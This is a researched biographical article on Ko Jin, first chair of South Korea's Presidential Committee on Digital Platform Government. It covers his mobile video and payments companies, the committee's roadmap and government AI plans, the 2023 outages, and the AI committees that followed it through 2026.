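# Ko Jin, first chair of South Korea's Presidential Committee on Digital Platform Government

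## What did Ko Jin do before he was appointed in 2022?

Ko Jin (고진) is a South Korean engineer and technology entrepreneur, and the first chair of the Digital Platform Government Committee, a presidential advisory body on rebuilding public services around shared data and artificial intelligence. Digital Platform Government was President Yoon Suk Yeol's administration's programme to connect public data and deliver services jointly with citizens and companies on one digital platform. It was meant to replace e-government, the earlier model, under which ministries put their services online mostly through separate systems.

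His name has several English spellings. Lee's article in the newspaper Asia Economy, *President Appoints 'Go Jin', Son of Go Gun, as Chair*, uses "Go Jin" in the headline and "Ko Jin" in the text. *Dr. Jean Koh*, the World Governments Summit's speaker profile for its 2024 annual conference in Dubai, uses both "Jean Koh" and "Koh Jean", which puts the family name first as in Korean.

Ko earned a degree in electronic engineering at Seoul National University and a doctorate in computer engineering at Syracuse University. Lee doesn't give the year of either degree or the subject of the doctoral thesis. According to the same article, Ko was one year below Yoon at Daekwang Elementary School. Yoon was born in December 1960, so Ko was probably born in 1961 or early 1962 and would have been in his early thirties when he started his first company. Lee also reported that Ko is the son of former Prime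 Minister Goh Kun.

### Barovision and video on early mobile phones

Ko founded that company, Barovision, in 1994. Its Korean name appears as both 바로비전 and 바로비젼, and some English texts call it "Varo Vision". Lee calls it a wireless internet solutions company, while the Dubai profile credits Ko with leading the Korean video compression industry. Both can be true, because video was among the hardest things to send over a wireless link, but neither can apply to the firm's first years. Korea's first commercial network using CDMA, the digital standard that let many phones share the same radio frequencies, opened only in 1996. MPEG-4, the video standard Barovision later worked on, dates from 1999. What the company sold before then is unclear.

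Barovision's technical work is better documented by the mid-2000s. *Real-time MPEG-4 Video Encoder for Live Video Service over CDMA network* (이, 송 and colleagues, 2006) describes a system for sending live video to mobile phones. One of its four authors worked at Barovision's New Media Research Institute and the others at Seoul National University and Samsung; Ko was not among them. The team made as few assumptions as possible about the network, so that an operator could move the system to a newer type of network without much redesign. The paper cites an April 2004 technical report by Barovision's "Video Codec Group" on improving the performance of a real-time MPEG-4 encoding system. So by 2004 Barovision had its own engineers working on codecs, which compress video and restore it for viewing, and their work covered live video as well as stored clips.

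Video compression was worth paying for because uncompressed video was too large for the mobile connections of the time. QCIF, a common picture format for phones then, measured 176 by 144 pixels. Uncompressed video usually takes 12 bits per pixel on average, so QCIF video at 30 frames a second comes to about 9.1 million bits a second. In a paper they revised in 2003, Kim and Park, engineers at Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, described a codec chip that handled this picture size and frame rate for connections of 128,000 or 144,000 bits a second. Even at the faster speed, the encoder had to shrink the video about 63-fold, because one minute of uncompressed video would have taken more than an hour to arrive.

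An MPEG-4 encoder achieves most of this reduction by not repeating what it has already sent. It divides each frame into small blocks and searches the previous frame for a patch that looks like each block. When it finds one, it sends only the direction and distance of the movement and any remaining difference. A mathematical transform then separates the broad shapes in that difference from the fine detail, and the encoder rounds off the detail, which viewers are least likely to miss. Finally, it gives the shortest codes to the values that occur most often. If the result is still too large for the connection, the encoder rounds more coarsely and the picture gets blurrier.

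Live video makes each of these steps harder. A company can take all night to compress a film clip, but a live encoder running at 30 frames a second has about 33 milliseconds for each frame, and the search for matching blocks uses up much of that time. Radio links also lose data, and since each frame builds on the one before, a single loss can spoil the picture for some time. The works that 이 and colleagues cite cover faster block searches, control of the data rate, and recovery from transmission errors. They also cite an Intel note on programming its processors to do one of the decoding steps, which suggests that at least part of the system ran as software on ordinary computers.

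Barovision had foreign competition. The Finnish codec supplier Hantro (2004) opened a Korean office that April, saying that high-quality video was becoming a standard requirement for mobile devices. It was promoting codecs for VGA pictures, which have about twelve times as many pixels as QCIF. Hantro had a product to sell, but it was confident enough of Korean demand to pay for an office there. The Dubai profile describes Ko as a leader of the Korean industry but gives no sales figures or named customers, so that description is best read as praise from a conference biography. There is stronger evidence that Barovision did serious work on mobile video.

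### Galaxia Communications and the year 2008

According to the Dubai profile, Ko was both chief executive and chief technology officer of his second known company, Galaxia Communications, which worked in electronic payments and "O2O". Short for "online to offline", O2O covers things people buy online and use in a physical shop, such as a gift voucher on a phone. The World Government Summit's *Jean Koh*, the profile for the February 2023 conference, has the same wording, so the two pages amount to one source. Neither gives dates for his time at the company.

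Galaxia Communications became Galaxia Moneytree in September 2020, according to Stock Analysis' *Galaxia Moneytree Co., Ltd*, a page of company data. *2022년 Top Pick #4* (최, 김 and 이, 2021), a report by analysts at the Korean broker Hana Financial Investment, says the company processes card payments for merchants and runs a service for small purchases by mobile phone, typically charged to the customer's phone bill. It was also the first company in Korea to issue mobile gift vouchers. Payments brought in 65.2 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2021, and online-to-offline (O2O) services 29.7 per cent. Its revenue for 2020 was 81 billion won. Hyosung ITX, an affiliate of the Hyosung industrial group, held 58.98 per cent of the shares together with three other shareholders. The company may have been much smaller when Ko ran it.

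Barovision and Galaxia were probably the same company at different stages, or two companies that merged. The company data site StoxRay lists Galaxia Moneytree's founding date as 5 October 1994, the same year Ko founded Barovision. Phone payments and mobile vouchers were not a business in 1994, so the company must have started out doing something else. StoxRay also lists a "multimedia solution" business, with codecs, encoding and streaming for wired and wireless networks, which is unusual for a payments firm but closely matches Barovision's speciality. This evidence is circumstantial, because many firms date from 1994 and a payments company could have bought a codec business from someone else. A stock exchange filing that records a merger or change of name would confirm the link.

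The year 2008 is also uncertain. Lee's article says Ko founded Barovision in 1994 and was "its CEO in 2008", which is odd because a founder would presumably have run the firm from the start. He may have given up the title and taken it back. The English text may also have merged two lines of a CV, one for founding Barovision in 1994 and one for becoming chief executive of Galaxia in 2008. Asia Economy's English pages do contain errors of this kind. Park's *Martial Arts, Metaverse Association and Industry Collaborate on Digital Transformation* is about a trade association whose Korean abbreviation, 무협, is also the word for martial arts fiction. If Galaxia is Barovision's successor, the second explanation fits the dates well, since StoxRay dates the company's stock market listing to 20 July 2007. A change of name or ownership soon afterwards would explain why 2008 stood out in Ko's career. This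 is conjecture, and the only firm date for his business career is 1994.

### Industry associations

When Yoon appointed him, Ko headed the Korea Metaverse Industry Association. "Metaverse" was the fashionable term for shared virtual spaces where people meet through digital figures, or avatars. Lee calls Ko the association's chairman, while the World Economic Forum's *Korea's new innovation strategy* lists him as co-chair. Both may be right, because English reports often shorten "co-chair" to "chairman". Neither source gives the date he took the post.

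Associations like this one represent their member companies to government and arrange partnerships with other industries. In March 2022 the Korea Metaverse Industry Association signed an agreement with the Korea International Trade Association to promote the metaverse industry and help trading companies adopt digital technology. According to Park, the metaverse association's vice chairman, Jo Gyu-jo, represented it at the signing.

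The government was encouraging such cooperation. Jo reported in *Metaverse Alliance Launched* that on 18 May 2021 the Ministry of Science and ICT held a launch ceremony for an alliance that included the three big mobile carriers, Hyundai Motor and Naver Labs. The Korea Times' *Korea launches 'metaverse' alliance* put the membership at 17 companies and eight industry groups. Members were to share information on technology and trends, set up a group to discuss ethical and cultural questions, and run joint development projects, while the ministry would help companies build an open platform. The idea had not yet produced much. The newspaper's example of the technology in use was a welcoming ceremony for new university students that SK Telecom had held in virtual reality that March.

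One of the eight groups was the Korea Mobile Internet Business Association (MOIBA). Ko had founded a mobile video company, so a post there would have suited him, but it is unconfirmed whether he held one. The Korea Times' account of the alliance does not mention him.

### Advisory posts and the appointment

Ko began advising public bodies well before the metaverse became a policy subject. From 2014 to 2018 he sat on the Convergence Research Committee of the National Research Council of Science and Technology, which oversees Korea's government-funded research institutes. In Korean science policy, "convergence" means research that combines disciplines or brings several institutes into one project. Ko suited the committee because his specialty, sending video over phone networks, involves both computing and telecommunications.

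Ko next served on President Moon Jae-in's Fourth Industrial Revolution Committee, from 2017 to 2019. The presidential committee was named after a popular term for the economic changes expected from artificial intelligence, large-scale data and connected machines. Its first chair, Chang Byung-gyu, was also a technology entrepreneur, best known for founding the games company Krafton. Yoon followed this precedent from his predecessor's government when he later chose a businessman to lead a presidential committee on technology.

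Ko held advisory roles under both conservative and liberal presidents. He joined the research council's committee under the conservative Park Geun-hye and stayed on it after Moon, a liberal, took office in 2017. Yoon, a conservative, brought him back in 2022. The school connection with Yoon may have helped, though there is no way to tell how much, but Ko already had experience of government technology committees before Yoon entered politics.

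Yoon won the presidential election in March 2022 and took office that May. In the weeks between, a transition committee turned his campaign promises into plans for government, and Ko led its task force on Digital Platform Government. He therefore worked on the programme before a permanent body existed to run it. Lee summarised the aim as services tailored to each citizen, built on a platform that links all data. Yoon complained that under the existing system, the government decided alone what to provide. He wanted officials to work with the private sector, and companies to become partners in innovation.

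The case for choosing a chair from industry for such a programme was obvious. Ko had built a technology company and run a payments firm, a business that depends on connecting different organisations' systems. But the programme would also require ministries to open up systems they had built and controlled themselves. Ko's experience of government was as an adviser, and Lee's account of his career includes no civil service post.

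Yoon appointed Ko chair on 29 July 2022, and the committee launched on 2 September. Cha reported in *President Yoon's Direct Digital Platform Government Committee Launches Today* that Ko joined at the launch as one of its 19 private members.

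## What did Ko Jin do and argue for as chair?

Ko served on the committee with 18 other private members and four officials: the ministers of finance, of science and ICT, and of the interior and safety, and the head of the Personal Information Protection Commission, the privacy regulator. The committee had six subcommittees with three private members each, covering AI and data, infrastructure, services, government working methods, the industrial ecosystem, and information security. To judge by the names Cha listed, more than half of the 18 came from technology companies, including Naver, Kakao's healthcare business, the telecoms operator KT and SAP Korea. Most of the others were academics, and one came from a consumer federation.

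### The committee's powers

As an advisory body, the committee could urge ministries to connect their systems but could not order them to. According to *Strengthening governance, investment, and skills for digital government*, a review of Korea's digital government by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Ministry of the Interior and Safety held the power to approve digital projects. The ministry also decides which digital investments come first and can require outside reviews of projects. Other public bodies must consult it when they plan a project. The OECD describes Ko's committee as a co-ordination body.

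On the day the committee launched, its leaders tried to answer doubts about its power. Ryu Je-myung, who headed its supporting team, told reporters that Yoon considered the committee "not merely advisory in practice" and had asked to hear directly about any obstacles, according to Cha's *President Yoon's Direct Digital Platform Government Committee Launched*. Ko said the committee would plan, coordinate and evaluate major projects and report to the Cabinet every quarter.

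The committee still could not overrule a minister, but a minister who refused to share a database might have to explain the refusal to the president. That threat would work only while the president cared about the programme.

In May 2023 the committee reorganised its work around 16 task forces, one for each key task. The ministries still had to carry out the tasks. According to Asia Economy's *Digital Platform Government, Committee Operation Transitions to TF System*, the committee would monitor their progress and mediate when they disagreed with each other or with companies.

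### Why Ko wanted to replace e-government

Ko made his case to an international audience in a World Economic Forum article in January 2023. He started with the success of e-government in Korea, which had ranked between first and third in the United Nations' e-government index since 2010. But each ministry had developed and upgraded its own systems, usually through an affiliated organisation. That produced some excellent services, such as Hometax for taxes, WorkNet for jobs and Bokjiro for welfare, but it also strengthened the barriers between ministries and made their systems harder to connect. Someone who needed help from several ministries still had to deal with each one separately. Commercial platforms and the pandemic had also led people to expect more from public services.

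Ko's diagnosis is plausible, and the OECD agrees that separate systems are a serious obstacle. But the OECD's support isn't fully independent, because on this point it cites a 2023 World Economic Forum text that appears to be Ko's own article.

Ko's argument about cost was weaker. He wrote, without giving figures, that cloud computing would reduce total costs by replacing the cost of building and running systems with a fee based on use. Paying by use saves money when a system is often idle, but it can cost more when the system is always busy.

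He then set the government four tasks:

- build shared infrastructure that connects existing systems and lets companies offer public services through their own products;
- open up the public data that people most want, and remove rules that get in the way;
- use AI and data to change how officials work, and train them to do so;
- create a secure environment in which people can check who has looked at their personal information.

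At a press conference on 31 January 2023, Ko said "it is the fault of the government system" that agencies demand so much paperwork, according to Baek's *Digital platform committee vows to offer paperless gov't services*. He argued that agencies could get the information they needed from each other. By then the committee had 71 outside experts working for its subcommittees, which had met more than 100 times and were choosing from about 140 possible tasks, according to Kang's *Go Jin, Chair of the Digital Platform Government Committee*.

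### How a benefit claim would change

A May 2023 interview with Ko, Asia Economy's *Go Jin, Chairperson of the Diplejeong Committee*, includes an imagined case based on the government's plan. In it, a woman called Ms Lee applies for a helper to care for her and her newborn. After her first child was born, she had to leave the baby with relatives while she collected a family relation certificate, a birth certificate and other papers. This time she only has to apply, because the public sector already holds the information.

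The family relation certificate shows why this takes more than a better website. The judiciary sent these certificates to the executive branch as PDF files, and local officials had to type the key details into their own systems. Under the plan, the judiciary would send the underlying data, which computers could use directly. The committee could not give orders to the courts or the ministries, but Kang reported that its representatives visited the court administration in early 2023 and reached an understanding on joint services.

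### The roadmap and the budget

Ko had promised Yoon a roadmap by March 2023, and the committee presented it on 14 April. Under the plan, described in Asia Economy's *Integration of Over 1,500 Public Services by 2026*, people could use a single ID for more than 1,500 services by 2026. An AI "Benefit Notifier" would tell them which of 1,021 central government benefits suited their circumstances. Ko said the government offered roughly 10,000 benefits, so the notifier would cover only about a tenth of them. Companies could build 220 public services, such as booking a vehicle inspection, into their own apps. The public sector would also halve its paper use.

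The best-known promise was to stop asking people for documents the government already held. The committee expected this to save 2 trillion won a year, or a little under 40,000 won per person in Korea. Most of the savings would be in people's own time and expenses rather than in the government's budget.

In December 2022, the programme's planned budget for 2023 was 405 billion won, including 150.3 billion for a first group of projects, according to Cha in *400 Billion Invested to Accelerate Yoon's Pledge for a 'Digital Platform Government'*. Ko wanted ministries to start on suitable projects before the roadmap was ready. On 4 September 2023, the committee announced a planned 2024 budget of 926.2 billion won, an increase of 121 per cent. Ko said the increase showed the government's "strong will" at a difficult time for public finances, according to Asia Economy's *Yoon Government Shows Commitment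 to Digital Transformation*.

That figure was a proposal that the National Assembly still had to approve. The Korea Times editorial *Digital disaster* (2023) put the 2024 figure at 792 billion won that autumn, and it is unclear why the two differ. The total combined projects from many ministries, 20 of which had requested a combined 1.4 trillion won. The largest item Asia Economy listed was 75.8 billion won for moving government systems to the cloud. Services based on hyper-scale AI would get 11 billion. The items it listed add up to about 153 billion won, a sixth of the total. Some of the increase may therefore have come from ministries putting the programme's name on work they would have done anyway.

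### The plan for a government hyper-scale AI

The roadmap also included what the committee called the world's first hyper-scale AI built only for government. Ko described two phases in the May 2023 interview. In the first, a private company's model would learn from published government documents and help officials draft press releases and speeches. In the second, developers would train it further on internal documents, including unpublished ones, inside a separate secure area. The government would then use it in services for the public.

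The order made sense because an official can easily catch a mistake in a draft speech, and published documents contain few secrets. A model trained on confidential files could reveal parts of them, and a wrong answer about welfare could cause someone to lose a benefit.

Ko wanted Korean companies to supply the technology. In June 2023, Daum News' *Korea to introduce hyper-scale AI for government administrative services* reported on a magazine column in which he described the "DPG Hub", a platform to connect public and private data and services. A diagram of the hub listed Naver, SK Telecom, LG Electronics and Kakao Brain as AI suppliers. Earlier plans had included OpenAI and Google, but both were removed because of concerns about using foreign models in a government project.

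Two of the chosen groups, Naver and Kakao, had executives on the committee's AI and data subcommittee. Song Ho-cheol of the software company Douzone Bizon, who sat on the infrastructure subcommittee, was leading the hub project, which he said had to connect about 17,000 separately developed systems. Companies that could profit from the programme were therefore helping to design it, although the committee needed people who understood the technology and there is no evidence that any of these members acted improperly.

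The AI plan soon fell behind the roadmap, which called for the government to introduce the model in 2024. In March 2024, officials were still conducting a "final review" of whether to adopt it as policy and were aiming for 2025, according to Asia Economy's *National LLM to Be Developed by 2025*. A committee official said everyone was being cautious because the project needed private investment and was the government's first attempt. Handing sensitive documents to private companies also raised security concerns.

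### What had reached the public by April 2024

The clearest progress was in reducing paperwork. By 2 April 2024, almost a year after the roadmap, people could apply for 120 services without attaching documents, according to Asia Economy's *Civil Complaints and Public Required Documents Are Disappearing*. That was 8 per cent of the target of 1,498 by 2026. The government expected to reach about 420 by the end of 2024. One of the 120, a phone plan discount that families could claim without a family relation certificate, closely resembled Ms Lee's case. The Ministry of the Interior and Safety was running this work, so Ko's committee deserves more credit for the plan and coordination than for the delivery.

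There was also some progress in opening public services to private apps. In December 2022 the committee said that people would be able to book trains on SRT, a high-speed rail service, outside the public app. By November 2023 Kakao Mobility was demonstrating SRT bookings in its Kakao T app at a government exhibition in Busan, as described in Asia Economy's *Some Regrets Due to System Failure... but the 'Digital Government' Continues* (2023).

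Other activity was preparatory. On 18 September 2023 Ko and the mayor of Sejong, where many ministries have their offices, signed an agreement to extend the programme to the region. Smart City Korea's *Sejong City-Presidential Digital Platform Government Committee Agreement on the 18th* (2023) also reported the first meeting of a local council that included universities and companies.

### Ko at the G7 meetings

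Ko attended the G7 ministers' meetings on industry, technology and digital policy in Italy on 14 and 15 March 2024. Korea took part as a guest, and in their joint declaration, *閣僚宣言* (2024), the G7 ministers welcomed Korea alongside Brazil, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates.

In Trento, Ko said the government ultimately aimed to meet all of people's needs through "just one search bar", similar to a chatbot's input box and powered by the government's own hyper-scale AI. This went further than the 2023 roadmap, in which people would still choose from a list of services after logging in. With a search bar, they could describe a problem without knowing which service dealt with it. But they would also depend on the AI to understand the problem and find everything relevant, and they might not notice if it left out a benefit they had never heard of.

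Ko also reported results from a pilot that used AI in handling complaints and enquiries from the public. Waiting times had fallen by 14.5 per cent and officials' efficiency had risen by 10 per cent, according to Asia Economy's *Chairman Go Jin*.

The article does not say which office ran the pilot, how many cases it covered, how long it lasted or what "efficiency" meant. Without a comparison group, it is hard to know how much of the change came from AI, since waiting times also fall when fewer people call or more staff are on duty. Neither figure measures whether people got correct answers. The results are encouraging but weak evidence for letting AI handle everything through one search bar.

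When ministers discussed the risks of AI, Ko said Korea was considering a balanced policy that would keep AI safe without missing out on innovation. He didn't say what Korea would do if the two conflicted. He also encouraged countries to attend the AI safety summit that Korea and the United Kingdom were to host that May.

### Ko on AI risk and personal data

Ko made his fullest reported remarks on AI risk six months earlier, at a forum in Sharjah in the United Arab Emirates on 13 September 2023. "Many risks of AI have already surfaced," he said, according to Asia Economy's *Dipuljeong Gojin Chairman Emphasizes 'Government Role in the AI Era' in UAE*. He wanted guidelines to make sure AI benefited people, and thought governments should lead in writing them. He said Korea would let public bodies use companies' latest language models in a secure environment, and would propose ways to evaluate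 the reliability of generative AI fairly. He also said the country was preparing a bill of rights for the digital age, but did not say which rights it would include.

He was more specific about risks in the government's own use of AI. In the May 2023 interview he mentioned inaccurate answers, security and bias, and said further training in the secure area would improve reliability and remove bias. The claim about bias was too strong. Training can reduce bias, but government documents may reflect unfair past decisions that a model would learn. Little is on record about his views on wider dangers from AI, such as criminal misuse or systems that people cannot control.

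Privacy was a more immediate problem for his programme. Many Korean laws stop agencies from using data for anything other than the purpose for which they collected it, with some exceptions. In January 2023, Ko argued that agencies could apply the exceptions more broadly because the penalties for leaking data were already severe. But those penalties don't protect people from unwelcome uses of their data inside government, as limits on purpose do. A person might be happy for a welfare office to know about a family illness but not want other agencies to know.

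The roadmap partly dealt with this by requiring people's consent when agencies shared data in place of documents. When Asia Economy's interviewer asked about the concentration, misuse and leaking of personal information, Ko called protection one of the programme's most important prerequisites. He promised records of who had accessed people's information, which would help people discover misuse, though usually after it had happened. He also promised "zero trust" security, which keeps checking users even after they have logged in.

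### The November 2023 outages

The government's existing systems failed in November 2023, embarrassing the programme. The network that local officials use stopped working on a Friday, and the public portal Government24 went down later that day. It took 56 hours to restore service, and people filed 240,000 complaints, according to Cavanaugh's *South Korea's 56 hours of paralysis is a cyber resilience cautionary tale*. The Korea Times argued that the government had put organisation and "window dressing" ahead of stability.

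The state procurement website also went down on 23 November, the opening day of the Busan exhibition that Ko's committee was hosting with the interior ministry. *This time, it's the Public Procurement Service* (Park, Yu and Yi, 2023) reported that it was the third network crash in a week. Ko told the audience that "system failures are painful", but called them proof that the country needed long-term changes in its institutions and technology.

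That was a fair answer to anyone who thought the failures discredited digital government as a whole, but it was less convincing about the failures themselves. The government traced the first outage to a network switch in the system that checks officials' identities. A senior official said the switch had a duplicate, but the two had failed one after the other. Staff had also installed an update on a weekday, although the official manual called for weekends. Better testing and maintenance might have prevented the outage without changing the model of government.

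The failure also exposed a risk in Ko's plan to have people reach every service through one ID and one hub, since a fault there could stop them all. When ministries run separate systems, one can fail while the others keep working. Ko had promised in May that government and companies would jointly monitor systems to prepare for failures, but the outages showed that backup equipment needed as much attention as monitoring.

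### Outside assessments

서 (2023) argued in *국내 디지털플랫폼정부 구현을 위한 정책연구* that the idea of "platform government" was so broad and vague that it made officials' work harder. 서 sorted the programme's detailed tasks into four types: combining public systems, providing data through a single channel, communicating with the private sector, and producing new services with it. 서 found that the emphasis was on combining systems. Ko had presented the programme as a partnership with citizens and companies, but on this evidence most of the effort went into the older job of getting government computers to work together.

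The OECD is more favourable, praising the strong political support for digital government in Korea and saying the committee helped bring ministries, companies and academics together. Its *Leveraging AI for government transformation* ranks Korea first of 33 countries for how prepared its government is to use AI, with a score of 0.89 out of 1 against an average of 0.53. Those scores are for 2023, when the committee was a year old, so they mostly reflect earlier work. The OECD also wants stronger ethical oversight and more openness about how the government uses AI. Its *Digital Government Review of Korea* suggests public registers of the AI systems in use.

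The OECD's account also makes the programme look less new than Ko suggested when he called it a "paradigm shift". The interior ministry has to write a digital government plan every five years, whoever is president. Its plan for 2021 to 2025, which predates the committee, already included asking people for information only once, telling them about benefits they could claim, and moving all public systems to the cloud. Ko's committee gave these goals more money and the president's backing. But the OECD warns that frequent changes in national agendas can disrupt projects and waste investment, and that new committees can add barriers between ministries.

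## How long did Ko Jin serve, and what did he do next?

Ko chaired the Digital Platform Government Committee for roughly two years, though the exact date he left is unconfirmed. Yoon appointed him on 29 July 2022, and he was still chair when he spoke to G7 ministers in Trento on 15 March 2024. The Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024), a briefing from 26 September of that year, lists him as the committee's "former Chairman". He therefore served for at least 19 and a half months and at most a little under 26.

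His term most likely ran out. When the committee launched, Cha reported that private members, including Ko, would serve for two years. That term would have ended in late July 2024 if counted from his appointment, or at the start of September if counted from the launch, and both dates fit. But Yoon appointed Ko five weeks before giving the other 18 their letters, and different rules may have applied to the chair. The regulation that set up the committee should show whether they did.

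Ko could also have resigned before his term ended. A serious falling-out with Yoon seems unlikely, because Yoon gave him another presidential appointment that September.

Kim Chang-kyung (김창경) may have succeeded Ko as chair, but neither the appointment nor its date is confirmed. Suh Bo Ram became head of the committee's secretariat on 31 May 2024, but that was the top staff job, not the chair. According to a Development Asia speaker profile, Suh had previously been deputy minister for digital government at the Ministry of the Interior and Safety. That ministry approved digital projects, so Suh's appointment may have made cooperation easier but also brought the committee closer to a ministry it was supposed to push.

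The World Economic Forum's undated web profile, *Digital Platform Government*, still lists Ko as chairman. Such pages often stay online long after people change jobs, so the listing is not evidence that he served longer.

### The National AI Committee

Ko's next confirmed role was on the National AI Committee, which some official English texts call the Presidential Committee on AI. Yoon launched it on 26 September 2024 to set national AI policy and help make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers.

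Yoon chaired this committee himself. Its other members were 30 people from outside government, ten ministers, the president's senior secretary for science and technology, and a deputy director of the National Security Office. Ko's previous committee had only four government members and a businessman as chair. The new one had more ministers serving alongside the president, which made it harder for them to ignore a decision. Ko was less senior than before. He was one of five subcommittee chairs, who ranked below the vice chair, Yeom Jae-ho, president of Taejae University.

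Ko led the Industry and Public Subcommittee. "Public" means the public sector, so the name suggests the group dealt with how companies and government bodies would adopt AI. Its detailed terms of reference are unconfirmed. The other four subcommittees covered technology and innovation, talent and infrastructure, law and regulation, and safety and trust.

The job suited Ko, who had already presented Korean policy in both areas. Asia Economy reported that at the G7 industry ministers' meeting in Verona on 14 March 2024, he described plans to bring AI into manufacturing, finance and logistics and to expand its use in healthcare and education. The government was also giving smaller companies and start-ups access to data and computing power. However, most of his work as chair had concerned the government's own systems, whereas the subcommittee's remit included industry.

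On the new committee, responsibility for AI safety went not to Ko but to Oh Hye-yeon, a professor at the science and technology university KAIST, who chaired the Safety and Trust Subcommittee. Privacy and copyright probably fell mainly to the Law and Regulation Subcommittee under the lawyer Kang Min-goo. Yoon promised to reform privacy and copyright rules gradually so that they protected "core values" without hindering innovation. As chair of the Digital Platform Government Committee, Ko had been responsible for both promoting AI in government and the safeguards around it. Separating the two jobs can help because people under pressure to get AI adopted may be slow to find fault with it. But it works only if the safety group hears about projects early enough to change them, and it is unclear how closely Ko's subcommittee and Oh's worked together.

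At the first meeting, Science Minister Yoo Sang-im outlined the national AI strategy, and Kwak Noh-jung, head of the chipmaker SK Hynix, presented companies' investment plans. Park Sung-taek, the vice minister of trade, industry and energy, gave the presentation closest to Ko's area, on the use of AI in industry. The presidential office did not quote Ko in its account of the meeting. It is unconfirmed whether he later made any proposals as subcommittee chair.

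### How Lee replaced the National AI Committee

Yoon, who chaired the National AI Committee, declared martial law on 3 December 2024. The National Assembly impeached him on 14 December, suspending his powers 11 weeks after the committee's launch. The Constitutional Court removed him from office on 4 April 2025, and Lee Jae-myung, a liberal, won the presidential election on 3 June.

Lee had promised during the campaign to give the committee a stronger role, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *‘AI 컨트롤타워’ 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025). His cabinet approved the rules for a replacement, the National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회), on 2 September 2025, according to MLex's *South Korea approves creation of reorganized, strengthened AI committee* (2025). The presidential decree took effect two days later and repealed the old committee's regulations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Presidential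 Decree No. 35735 establishing National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Committee*. The new committee held its launch ceremony on 8 September.

The president still chaired the committee, but its membership and powers grew. According to Shin & Kim, it went from 45 to 50 members and from one vice chair to three. The vice chair from the private sector became a full-time official, and the ministers of defence, health, environment, labour, and small businesses joined. The committee could now decide on long-term national strategy, coordinate AI policy and projects between ministries, and check whether ministries had carried them out. Ko's earlier committee had done similar work only in an advisory role.

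Under the committee's action plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), every participating ministry in Lee's government also had a chief AI officer of vice-ministerial rank. The president's senior secretary for AI chaired a council of these officers, so the president's office would know which official to contact when a shared project stalled.

The new committee divided Ko's old area in two. Jeonbuk National University (2025) listed eight subcommittees when it announced a professor's appointment to one of the committee's task forces. Two of the subcommittees were for "Industrial AX" and "Public AX", where AX is a Korean abbreviation for the shift to using AI throughout an organisation. The others covered technology, data, society, global cooperation, scientific talent, and defence and security. None had AI safety in its name, though some may have dealt with it.

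The committee worked quickly at first, holding about 100 meetings in three months, including an overnight debate, and producing a draft action plan by November 2025. The final version, dated February 2026, covers 2026 to 2028.

### What happened to Digital Platform Government

It is unconfirmed whether or when Lee's government formally abolished the Digital Platform Government Committee. The committee was still reporting results in 2024, and 정's *디지털에서 AI로, 다시 살펴볼 보완점* summarises a report from that year. The achievements it listed included fewer procedures that required proof of a registered personal seal, a mobile ID that made banking easier for Koreans abroad, and a service that let people see their medical records in one place. These changes were useful but much smaller than the single search bar Ko had described in Trento.

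The programme's work continued under another name. In August 2025, Lee's government published 123 national tasks, including one to build the world's leading "AI government". Most of the government's AI strategy belonged to the Ministry of Science and ICT, but this task went to the Ministry of the Interior and Safety. That ministry had run digital government before Ko's committee existed and kept its own department for it throughout. Returning the work there therefore took little reorganisation and left no need for a separate committee to lead it.

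정 warned that the name change would not solve the government's shortage of technical staff. Fewer than a quarter of civil servants held science and technology posts, and even fewer were computing specialists. Hiring contractors would help only if officials knew enough to supervise them. The shortage was also a weakness in Ko's plan for the government to use private companies' AI models, because officials would need to judge whether the models' answers were good enough.

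A fire that September showed whom the president now listened to on government computing. On 26 September 2025, workers at the government's data centre in Daejeon were moving lithium-ion batteries from a server room to the basement, to keep them away from the computers, when one sparked and caught fire. All 709 government systems at the centre stopped. Staff restored 693 of them in Daejeon by 14 November and moved the other 16 to a centre in Daegu. The recovery took 95 days, until 30 December, according to *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a report on reforming this infrastructure by the National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회).

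On 28 September, Lee told the new AI committee to redesign the government's information systems from the ground up. Under Yoon, that would have been an obvious job for the Digital Platform Government Committee. The fire also showed the limits of keeping systems separate, since these shared a building and failed together. Ko's plan to connect them would not have prevented this either, unless the government also kept working copies elsewhere.

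### Ha Jung-woo's return

Ha Jung-woo is the clearest personal link between Ko's committee and Lee's. Ha led an AI laboratory at the internet company Naver when he joined the Digital Platform Government Committee in 2022, and he chaired its AI and data subcommittee under Ko. Lee later made him the first presidential secretary for AI, and in that post he helped design the national AI strategy.

Ha joined the National AI Strategy Committee after its first full-time vice chair, Lim Mun-young, left to run in the National Assembly by-election of 3 June 2026. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, filled in, according to Asia Economy's *Deputy Prime Minister Baek Kyun to Also Serve as AI Strategy Committee*, an English translation that garbles his name. Ha had also left government to run for the Assembly, but lost and spent about four months out of office, according to Money Today's *Newly appointed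 Vice Chairman Ha Jeong-woo of the AI Strategy Committee*.

Ha became full-time vice chair on 31 August 2026. According to 장 (2026), in *[종합] "李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대*, the government expected the president's office to coordinate ministries, Ha's committee to set medium- and long-term strategy, and Bae's ministry to carry out policy.

In his inaugural speech, Ha promised to settle issues between ministries and "boldly remove obstacles on the ground", according to Financial News' *Rapid policy decisions, active coordination on key issues* (2026). Yoon had also been concerned with obstacles in 2022, when he asked Ko's committee to tell him about them directly. Getting ministries to work together was still a central problem in 2026, under a different president.

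Technology policy also shows continuity. Ha is a well-known supporter of "sovereign AI", the idea that a country should develop and control its own AI. Ko's committee had also favored domestic AI when it chose Korean suppliers over OpenAI and Google for its hub. Ko should not be credited with Ha's views, since Ha was the AI specialist and came from a company that stood to gain from the policy. If either influenced the other, it may have been Ha who influenced Ko.

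Ha chaired the committee's third full meeting on 6 November 2026, which about 60 people attended. 박 (2026) reported in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설* that the members approved seven new task forces and a common framework for ministries to follow when drafting AI laws.

### Ko in 2025 and 2026

Ko's post on the National AI Committee ended no later than 4 September 2025, when the decree repealed that committee's regulations, so he held it for at most a little over 11 months.

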